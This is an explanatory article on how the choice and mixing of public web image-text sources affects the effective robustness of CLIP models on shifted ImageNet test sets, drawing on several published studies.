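# How the choice and mixing of web data sources affects the robustness of CLIP models

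## CLIP, shifted test sets and effective robustness

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a method for training image-recognition models on pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 with models trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Other groups have since applied it to other data, and "CLIP" here means the method, regardless of who trained the model. OpenAI's models drew attention partly because their accuracy fell unusually little on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches instead of photographs. Researchers call this robustness to distribution shift.

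OpenAI kept CLIP's training set private, so anyone who wants to build a similar model has to choose among public sources: Flickr photos with their titles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia illustrations, stock photos, or pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Testing whether these sources produce equally robust models, and whether a mixture combines their strengths, requires a measure of robustness that does not simply reward higher overall accuracy.

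### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors, with similarity measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

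Take a batch of three pairs: a dog captioned "our dog at the beach", a church captioned "village church in snow" and a bicycle captioned "my new bike". The model computes all nine similarities between the three images and the three captions, which form a 3×3 grid with the true pairs on the diagonal. Suppose the dog photo has similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 with the three captions. The model multiplies these by a scale factor that it also learns. With a factor of 10 they become 3, 1 and 0.5, and exponentiating them and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The loss for this photo is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and it shrinks towards zero as the right caption pulls ahead of the other two. The same calculation runs down the columns, where each caption has to pick out its photo. For a batch of $N$ pairs with scaled similarities $s_{ij}$, the full loss is

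$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

CLIP's training needs no manual labels, because the other captions in the batch serve as the wrong answers. OpenAI used very large batches, so the model had to pick each image's caption out of 32,768.

A trained model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. OpenAI's web article *CLIP* gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The model encodes the image and the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then chooses the caption whose vector is closer to the image's. A task with a thousand classes needs a thousand captions. The model never trains on the benchmark's images, so its ability to recognise them comes from its web data.

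### ImageNet and the four shifted test sets

Most of the evidence on CLIP's robustness is based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that has been the main benchmark for image recognition for more than a decade. The standard version has about 1.2 million training images, many of them from Flickr, in 1,000 classes, and a separate test set. A shifted test set keeps some or all of the classes but changes the kind of image. If the images are real and unaltered, rather than photographs with added noise or blur, researchers call the change a natural distribution shift. Four such test sets recur throughout the literature.

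- ImageNet-V2 is a repeat of ImageNet's own test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, went back to Flickr, took images uploaded in a similar period, gave crowd workers the original instructions and ended up with 10,000 new images. Existing models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on them.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, cartoons, origami, toys, tattoos) of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected it as a deliberate opposite of ImageNet, whose annotators had instructions to take "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, got 7.9% of ImageNet images from these 200 classes wrong, and 63.9% of the renditions.
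- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, introduced, consists of black-and-white sketches. It matches ImageNet's test set in its classes and roughly in its size.
- ObjectNet shows real household objects against varied backgrounds, at odd rotations and from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

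These shifts have little in common. ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet in ways that are hard to see, ObjectNet changes the pose and setting of an object, and the remaining two replace photographs with other kinds of images, such as drawings. Training on a source with many drawings could therefore plausibly improve accuracy on ImageNet-R but not on ObjectNet.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

A model can score higher than another on a shifted test set because it is a better classifier in general, even if the shift reduces its accuracy more. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points from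 the standard test set, compared with 5 for model A.

Comparing the drops is not enough either, since the usual size of a drop depends on how accurate the model is. Taori and colleagues therefore measured each model against what one would expect at its level of accuracy. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, plotted accuracy on the shifted test set against accuracy on ImageNet, and fitted a line. Calling the fitted baseline $\beta$, they defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

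$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set. An ordinary ImageNet model has an effective robustness of about zero. A model above the line has a positive value, in percentage points.

ImageNet-V2 shows how effective robustness is calculated. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, put the usual loss for an ImageNet model at about 12 points, so a model with 75% on ImageNet gets about 63% on ImageNet-V2. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model with the same 75% would get about 69%. Its effective robustness is 69 − 63, or about 6 points. This is how much of the usual loss CLIP avoids, and it equals CLIP's own 6-point loss only by coincidence. More exact figures give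 a similar result. Recht and colleagues fitted the ImageNet-V2 line as $1.11 \times \mathrm{acc}_1 - 20.2$, in percent. Radford and colleagues report a CLIP model with 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 64.4%, so the model's effective robustness is 5.7 points.

A high value of $\rho$ does not make a model good. Taori and colleagues point out that a change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. Effective robustness identifies the line a model is on, but models on the same line can differ in accuracy.

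### Trend lines and the probit scale

Recht and colleagues could use plain percentages because their models covered a limited range of accuracies. Over a wider range the points follow a curve, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, straightened the plots by applying the probit function, the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 98% is about as long as the step from 50% to 84%. Taori and colleagues had earlier used the logit, which has much the same effect. On the probit scale, a straight line fitted to 219 ImageNet models accounts for 99.6% of the variation in their ImageNet-V2 scores.

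Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which one appears. There are two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and the images in each are points scattered around a mean $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the accuracy before the shift is $\Phi\!\left(\theta^{\top}\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\right)$. Writing down the accuracy after the shift in the same way and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both gives

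$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{b}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Every classifier trained on the original data then lies close to one line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, whatever its accuracy. But if a model has also trained on data that carries information about $\Delta$, its weights are no longer independent of the shift, and it can land above the line. Drawings in a web dataset could provide such information for ImageNet-R.

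### What moves the line

Experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues indicate that training on a random subset of the data moves a model along its line, while changing the distribution of the data can move it to another line. Nearly all later work on CLIP's data depends on this regularity.

The first half has strong support. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. The same happened when they reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and these models fell on the same line as those trained on all of it. Training for longer or changing the size of the network didn't change the line either. This makes effective robustness useful for comparing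 data sources, because a researcher can train some models on a few million pairs from Flickr and others on a few million from Wikipedia, at accuracies well below OpenAI's, and still learn which line each source produces.

Training on additional data does not always raise effective robustness. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested on ImageNet-V2, several trained on far larger collections were slightly above the line, including networks trained on a billion Instagram images (1.5 points) and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (2.1 points). But a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it. Miller and colleagues also found that the effect varied. Models trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, while the same procedure produced a different line for photographs from wildlife cameras.

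Not every pair of test sets produces a line. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can break the relationship or even reverse it, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse after the shift. Web captions are noisy, so the fit is worth checking each time. The four test sets above do seem to produce a line for ordinary ImageNet models. The fit is almost perfect on ImageNet-V2 and very good on ObjectNet ($r^2$ of 0.95), and Taori and colleagues report that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch follow broadly the same pattern. A fifth set, ImageNet-A, contains only images that a ResNet-50 got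 wrong. This puts a sharp bend in the plot at that network's accuracy, so many studies leave the set out.

### Fang and colleagues on the cause of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI's CLIP models were well above the ImageNet line, and they differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways that might explain the gap. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's architecture and size were not responsible. Fang and colleagues listed five remaining possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time (the class-name captions), and the contrastive loss (the matching game described above). They dismissed training set size because of the subsampling results and ran experiments on the other four.

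Isolating the effect of language in training requires images that have both captions and class labels. No such dataset existed at a useful scale, so Fang and colleagues built one. They started from an old ImageNet release that listed the web address of every image. They kept the addresses that pointed to Flickr, retrieved each photo's original title, description and tags, and removed profane text and any images outside the standard training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, about 94% of which have their class name in the text. They then trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier, with the same image encoder, on the labels. They also trained classifiers on random fractions of the images to compare the two methods at similar ImageNet accuracy.

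| Training on ImageNet-Captions (accuracy in %) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

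Training on all the images with labels gave much higher accuracy than training on them with captions. But effective robustness compares models at similar ImageNet accuracy, so the fair comparison is between CLIP and the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images, whose ImageNet scores lie on either side of CLIP's. CLIP falls between them on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, a little below both on ImageNet-Sketch and a little above both on ObjectNet. This puts CLIP on roughly the same line as the classifiers, and makes it far less robust than OpenAI's models. To test whether half a million captions were too few for the text encoder to learn much, Fang and colleagues started from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already trained on 400 million captions. With that encoder kept fixed, ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

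The next experiment instead started with data on which CLIP does become more robust, and removed most of the language. YFCC-15M is a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. Fang and colleagues searched this text for the names of ImageNet classes, labelled an image when exactly one class matched, and discarded the text. This left YFCC-Classification, with 1.7 million labelled images, or 11% of the original. They then took a network trained on all the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, and trained it further on the labelled images. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the full images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two are about equally robust. The labels still came from captions, but through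 a simple word search rather than a text encoder.

The two other candidates, caption wording and the contrastive loss, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred ways of writing the class-name captions, including some padded with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by sharply reducing accuracy, and mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. They also tested several image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet and found little or no effective robustness.

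Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. Language helps indirectly, because captions come with the images, so nobody has to label them by hand and the training collection can be far more varied. Much of this reasoning goes by elimination, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP. The direct evidence is that models trained on YFCC lie on a higher line than models trained on ImageNet, whether or not they use a text encoder. Later researchers revisited the comparison between CLIP and supervised classifiers using controlled mixtures of image styles. YFCC and much of ImageNet both come from Flickr, but ImageNet's builders searched for particular classes and had annotators reject anything that was not a photograph. The training distribution therefore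 depends on how people select images from a site as well as on which site they use.

The finding does not tell someone assembling a dataset which sources to choose. Fang and colleagues worked mainly with two datasets, YFCC-15M and ImageNet-Captions, and the second has fewer than a million images. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) pointed out this limit in *Quality Not Quantity*, where they trained CLIP on six web sources. Both of the earlier datasets come from Flickr, so they cannot show which other parts of the web would improve robustness, or on which test sets. Fang and colleagues also did not examine how combining several sources in the training data affects a model's line.

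## Experiments that train CLIP on one source at a time

Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six public web sources, training separate CLIP models on each and comparing their trend lines on the four shifted test sets. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* had earlier compared CLIP models trained on Flickr data with models trained on OpenAI's private collection, but it compared their accuracy, not their robustness. The two sources gave about equal accuracy on average across a large set of tasks, but accuracy on individual tasks sometimes differed by more than 10%. Flickr data gave better classifiers of birds and flowers, and the private data gave better classifiers of cars and pets.

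### The six sources

Four of the sources each come from a single website. The other two come from web pages in general and use alt-text, the description that a page's author attaches to an image for people and programs that cannot see it.

| Source | Origin | Pairs | Text used as the caption | Selection before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | Users' titles and descriptions | OpenAI's hand-written rules, which keep images with English text |
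| LAION | Web pages in Common Crawl, 2014–2021 | 15.5 million | Alt-text | CLIP-score filtering, then a random subset of images tagged as unlikely to be unsafe |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Alt-text | A placeholder replaces people's names |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums, 2008–2020 | 11.9 million | Titles of posts | Hand-picked forums with mostly photographs and few images of people |
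| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | Captions shown with the images | English text only |
| Shutterstock | Stock-photo site, crawled in 2021 | 15.5 or 11.8 million | The site's own captions | None described |

The preprint of the study gives 15,540,452 Shutterstock pairs, but the supplement to the published NeurIPS version gives 11,800,000. If the lower figure is right, the Shutterstock models had about a quarter less data than the LAION models, which would probably reduce their accuracy but should not move their trend line. WIT, the Wikipedia collection, is unrelated to OpenAI's private training set of the same name.

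The sources have very different kinds of captions. Among the random samples that Nguyen and colleagues printed, a Flickr user titled one picture "Mariposa Butterfly", a Wikipedia caption reads "An 1862 greenback five-dollar bill", and a Shutterstock caption describes a "Vector hand-drawn eucalyptus plant isolated on a white background".

None of the six sources is a raw sample of its website. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) describes the full Flickr collection as about 99 million unfiltered images with their posted titles. OpenAI's rules kept roughly one in seven. The builders of LAION discarded a similar proportion of their candidates. They used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the similarity between each image and its alt-text, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. The LAION data in these experiments therefore includes only pairs from Common Crawl that an existing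 CLIP model already scored as similar.

### Training and comparison

Nguyen and colleagues trained every model with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code. Each model has a ResNet-50 image encoder. By default, they trained for 16 passes over the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and the same image augmentations as OpenAI. Each batch held 1,024 pairs, compared with OpenAI's 32,768, and was split across eight GPUs.

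Using one recipe for all six sources removes differences in training method, but it does not give every model the same amount of training. Sixteen passes amount to 237 million pairs for YFCC but only 81 million for the Wikipedia data. Comparing one accuracy per source would have given the larger sources an advantage unrelated to the kind of images they contain. The researchers therefore varied the number of training pairs and passes to get models of different accuracy from each source, and compared the resulting trend lines. The Wikipedia line can still be compared with the others even though its models are less accurate.

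### Results on each test set

All six sources produced nearly the same trend line on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are of the same kind as ImageNet's. Measuring robustness on ImageNet-V2 alone would therefore make the sources seem interchangeable.

The other three test sets separate them:

- On ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of YFCC, RedCaps and WIT.
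- On ImageNet-Sketch, Shutterstock gave the best results.
- On ObjectNet, with its odd viewpoints and backgrounds, RedCaps had the highest effective robustness.

The ranking of the sources depends on the shift. RedCaps, for example, trailed on ImageNet-R but led on ObjectNet. The slopes of the lines also differed, so one source's advantage over another can grow or shrink as models become more accurate. LAION and CC-12M, the two sources built from alt-text, had similar effective robustness on all four test sets.

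Nguyen and colleagues found that carefully curated sources do not necessarily produce more robust models than minimally filtered ones. Curated sources include Wikipedia, whose images and captions go through more human checking than most text on the web, and RedCaps, which is collected from hand-picked forums. RedCaps is in the weaker group on ImageNet-R. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each candidate source separately, on several distribution shifts, before adding it to a training set.

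The study supports a ranking of the sources but doesn't give the exact differences between them. The results appear as scatter plots, and the code repository that Nguyen and colleagues released has scripts for downloading the data but no table of accuracies.

In a later study, *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on YFCC and on LAION, two of these sources, with up to 15 million pairs from each, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet. The margins below are the average effective robustness of the CLIP models minus that of the ImageNet models.

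| Margin over ImageNet-trained models (points) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 3 | 19 | 16 | 6 |

These margins are rough because they average over models of very different accuracy, but they agree with the ordering in the plots. The gap between the two sources is large on ImageNet-R, about as large on ImageNet-Sketch, and small on ObjectNet. There is no gap on ImageNet-V2.

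### Gains from more data of the same kind

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how much data from each source it takes to reach a given accuracy, which a trend line does not show. They trained models on random subsets of each source, ranging from 1 million to at most 15 million pairs. They repeated the training with three random seeds and plotted the logarithm of the error on ImageNet and on the four shifted test sets.

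The logarithm is useful because error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. If the error is $E \approx c\,n^{-k}$ for $n$ training pairs, then

$$\ln E \approx \ln c - k \ln n,$$

and each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-k}$. To take two invented values, with $k = 0.1$ a doubling would reduce an error of 70% to about 65%, and with $k = 0.2$ to about 61%. A source with a larger $k$ repays further collection better, even if its models start out worse.

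The six sources differed greatly in how fast error fell as the training subset grew, and the differences depended on the test set. LAION and CC-12M gave similar effective robustness, but their errors differed when the subsets were small. Two sources can therefore share a trend line and still differ in value to someone who can train on only a few million pairs. The researchers present these curves as a first attempt with very little tuning, so a source might look inefficient merely because the shared settings suit it badly.

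### Limits of the comparison

Switching sources changes the images, captions and selection rules all at once. Shutterstock's lead on sketches could come from the site's many illustrations, from captions that name what is in the picture, or from both. LAION's lead over YFCC on renditions could also come from the selection method, since LAION's pairs were selected with a CLIP model and YFCC's with hand-written rules. Nguyen and colleagues list a comparison between LAION and an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl as future work. The results show that the choice among these six datasets matters, but not whether the effect comes from the websites or from what people later did with their contents.

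The models also have low accuracy. Fang and colleagues' CLIP model, trained on the 15 million pairs in YFCC-15M, reached 37.9% on ImageNet. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs with the same ResNet-50 encoder, reaches 59.6%, according to *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021), which introduced a more data-efficient variant of CLIP. Low accuracy makes trend lines harder to tell apart, because models close to random guessing do badly on every test set. Nguyen and colleagues saw straight trends among classifiers with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet and left lower accuracies for later work.

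Effective robustness is also measured relative to ImageNet accuracy for models that never trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues found that replacing ImageNet with a test set drawn from YFCC made the ImageNet models look more robust than the YFCC models. When they used accuracy on both ImageNet and a test set matching the models' web source to predict accuracy under distribution shift, average effective robustness fell from 2.6 to 0.8 points for YFCC models and from 6.0 to zero for LAION models.

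### Whether the lines hold at larger scale

Full-scale versions of these experiments would have been very expensive. One of OpenAI's CLIP models took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, and the study would have needed several models for each source and each mixture. Instead of running them, Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for expecting their lines to extend to larger models and datasets.

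1. In OpenAI's own results, CLIP's performance follows regular trends as computing power increases, and its accuracy on shifted test sets follows a straight line. The models in those plots include one with a ResNet-50 encoder.
2. The developers of OpenCLIP report that their models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer share the effective-robustness trend of OpenAI's models, which trained on 400 million.
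3. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on as little as 1% of a dataset stay on the line of the full dataset. The 5 to 15 million pairs used here are between 1% and 4% of OpenAI's 400 million.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Small models trained on different data can all share one trend with OpenAI's models only on a test set where the data source makes little difference. That is plausible for ImageNet-V2, but it cannot be true of ImageNet-R, where the six sources have different trend lines and so cannot all match OpenAI's.

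The third reason applies best to LAION. Nguyen and colleagues took a random 15 million pairs from a much larger dataset, so a larger LAION sample would come from the same distribution. The 11.9 million pairs from RedCaps, however, are nearly the whole dataset. A RedCaps ten times the size would need other forums, perhaps with other kinds of pictures, and that could move its line. The same goes for the English captions on Wikipedia.

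In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of dataset size directly. They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs from LAION-5B, a later and larger LAION release, and evaluated them zero-shot. The tenfold increase did not noticeably change the trend line on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch. They suspect that any effect of size would take much larger differences to detect.

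### Source differences after fine-tuning

All the results so far concern zero-shot classification. People often fine-tune a CLIP model, which means continuing its training on labelled images from their own task. Fine-tuning could erase the differences between models trained on different sources, since every model then learns from the same labelled images.

In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same six sources and a smaller Conceptual Captions dataset. For the main comparison, they cut each source to 2.7 million pairs so that size could not explain the results. They trained a CLIP model on each source and fine-tuned it on nine classification tasks, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 labelled images per class, or all that were available. The table gives the models' accuracies on three of the tasks: CIFAR-100 (small images in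 100 classes), textures such as "banded" and "bubbly", and breeds of cats and dogs.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 per class | CIFAR-100, all images | Textures, 10 per class | Textures, all images | Pets, 10 per class | Pets, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 46 | 83 | 52 | 69 | 43 | 87 |
| LAION | 46 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 42 | 86 |
| CC-12M | 45 | 83 | 48 | 66 | 42 | 86 |
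| RedCaps | 43 | 84 | 49 | 65 | 49 | 88 |
| YFCC | 38 | 83 | 45 | 63 | 38 | 84 |
| WIT | 36 | 82 | 42 | 61 | 34 | 83 |
| No CLIP training | – | 73 | – | 45 | – | 68 |

With ten labelled images per class, the best source beats the worst by 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 15 on pets. With all the labelled images, the gaps shrink to 2 and 5 points. Entezari and colleagues conclude that the choice of source matters most when labelled images are scarce, and that the difference largely disappears when there are many.

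The texture task fits this conclusion less well. Its gap narrows only from 10 points to 8, so Shutterstock is still clearly ahead of WIT after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Entezari and colleagues attribute this to some tasks having far fewer images per class, even in their full datasets. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, enough to teach a model most of what it lacked. A source can therefore still matter after full fine-tuning if the dataset is small. Differences of about a point mean little here, because the researchers tried many fine-tuning settings and kept the best test result for each model.

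Using even the worst source improved accuracy over using none, by 9 points on CIFAR-100 and about 15 points on the other two tasks. The ranking of the sources partly resembles the zero-shot results. Shutterstock and LAION do well on many tasks, and WIT is usually last, this time with exactly as many pairs as the other sources. RedCaps again does especially well in one area, in this case pets. These accuracies were measured on ordinary test images from each task, so they do not show which models would hold up best if the images changed.

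Entezari and colleagues also found that the amount of data needed varied widely by source. After fine-tuning, a model trained on 2.7 million LAION pairs did about as well as one trained on 15 million YFCC pairs. But for every task they compared except CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million hand-labeled images was a better starting point than CLIP trained on 15 million LAION pairs. CLIP needed about 2 billion pairs to catch up on textures and two other tasks, and it still trailed on pets. The 2-billion-pair model also had a different image encoder, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

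The source effect does not depend on CLIP's training method. Entezari and colleagues repeated the comparison for Shutterstock, CC-12M and RedCaps with the image-only method SimCLR, and again the sources differed mainly when there were few labelled images. *How well do contrastively trained models transfer?* (Shariatnia, Entezari and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study, compared several training methods on YFCC, Conceptual Captions and a larger version of ImageNet. After accounting for ImageNet accuracy, models trained on the same source by different methods transferred about equally well to new tasks.

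There is less evidence about robustness after fine-tuning. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned models on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras with 182 animal classes. They tested the models on new pictures from the same cameras and on pictures from cameras the models had never seen. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The task is suitable because Miller and colleagues had found that models first trained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher line than models trained on iWildCam alone.

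After fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on 15 million YFCC pairs and on 15 million LAION pairs all fell on the ImageNet line, as did OpenAI's models trained on 400 million pairs. Changing the source moved scores along the line but did not change robustness to new cameras. Without fine-tuning, models trained on YFCC and LAION had been far apart on ImageNet-R.

Experiments with ordinary classifiers in the same study gave similar results. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained networks on equal numbers of images from ImageNet or from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and found similar robustness on iWildCam, although iNaturalist is much closer to the task. Only a drastic change in the images made a clear difference. Pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than pretraining on photographs, but more than no pretraining.

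The amount of pre-training data did shift the line in these experiments. Networks pre-trained on 5,000 images were about as robust as those trained on iWildCam alone, while those pre-trained on 25,000 were much more robust. This is consistent with the finding that random subsets stay on one line, because fine-tuning always used the same 130,000 wildlife photographs, so shrinking the pre-training set gradually made the model equivalent to one trained only on those photographs. CLIP's web sources are far larger than the pre-training sets for which this happened.

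The CLIP part of the study was a preliminary check on a single task. It covered YFCC, LAION and OpenAI's data, but left out RedCaps and Shutterstock, the sources with the most distinctive zero-shot results. The test images came from new cameras, with different backgrounds and lighting, but they were all photographs, so the test could not show whether Shutterstock's advantage on sketches would survive fine-tuning.

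## Evidence on why sources differ: captions, concepts and overlap with the test sets

Web sources differ in several ways that could affect a CLIP model. Captions on one site may describe the pictures better than captions on another. A source may also contain more examples of a benchmark's classes, or near-copies of its test images. Researchers have examined each possibility, but most measured accuracy, and a change that makes a model more accurate can leave it on the same trend line. Some of the evidence is also only correlational.

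### How well captions describe the images

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Stanford researchers compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone. Both models used the same image encoder, augmentations and images, so they differed mainly in whether they learned from captions or from altered copies of each image. The researchers then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its output for each of 12 recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

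The study used about 100,000 images from each of three datasets. COCO shows everyday scenes, with captions by paid annotators who were told to describe only the important parts and avoid proper names. Conceptual Captions has 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt-text. The third dataset was YFCC without OpenAI's filtering.

| Average accuracy on 12 tasks (%) | COCO | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
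|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no captions | 56.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| CLIP, one original caption per image | 57.5 | 53.1 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, one machine-written caption per image | – | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| CLIP, five machine-written captions per image | – | 57.8 | 58.8 |

SimCLR's accuracy hardly varied between datasets, which suggests that the images were about equally useful for these tasks. CLIP's accuracy was 23 points lower on YFCC than on COCO. To test whether the captions were responsible, the researchers replaced them with captions written by BLIP, an existing captioning model. This raised CLIP's accuracy on YFCC by 20 points with the same images. The result is strong evidence that captions matter, although BLIP had learned from captioned images, so its captions added outside knowledge.

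The researchers also used BLIP to score how well each dataset's original captions matched the images. COCO scored highest and YFCC lowest. They estimated that one COCO pair was worth about two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. People who post a photograph seldom describe what it shows. For example, one YFCC sample printed by Nguyen and colleagues has the title "Ice at One Mile" and a description that gives the day's low temperature.

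Inconsistent wording had a smaller effect. The Stanford researchers generated COCO captions from lists of the objects in each image. Captions that named every object, always using the same word for each, gave 59.2% accuracy, higher than a single human caption did. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the captions named only some of the objects, and to 56.6% when they also switched between synonyms. Using five of these incomplete, inconsistent captions per image raised it to 58.9%.

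The benefit of better captions shrinks as the dataset grows. With 500,000 YFCC pairs, CLIP reached 58.8% on the original captions and 61.8% on BLIP's, a gain of 3 points, compared with 20 on the smaller dataset. Keeping only original captions that resembled COCO's gave 60.4%. The models in the six-source study trained on 5 to 15 million pairs, so poor captions probably hurt them less than they hurt the models in the small experiments. The Stanford study measured accuracy on ordinary tasks and did not estimate effective robustness.

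### Caption quality in YFCC, CC-12M and LAION

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on openly licensed Flickr photographs from the full YFCC collection. Only about 31% of their 67 million images had any accompanying text, and this was often just a title or a web address. The most frequent captions in YFCC, listed in the paper's supplement, include "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA" (184,889 times), "SONY DSC" (123,128 times) and a lone full stop (43,227 times).

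These captions are useless for training, but they are a small part of the problem. The ten most frequent account for about 720,000 images, under 1% of the full collection, and OpenAI's rules probably removed many of them from the 15-million subset. Human-written text that doesn't describe the picture is more common.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, estimated how often web images and their captions are mismatched. They compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects and scenes, from 27 test datasets. For each image-text pair, they searched the caption for these concepts and used an image-tagging model to find them in the picture. They counted a pair as mismatched if the caption and picture had none of these concepts in common. The mismatch rate was 36% in YFCC-15M, 17% in CC-12M and 5% in LAION-400M. A low rate is expected for LAION-400M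 because it was filtered by CLIP score.

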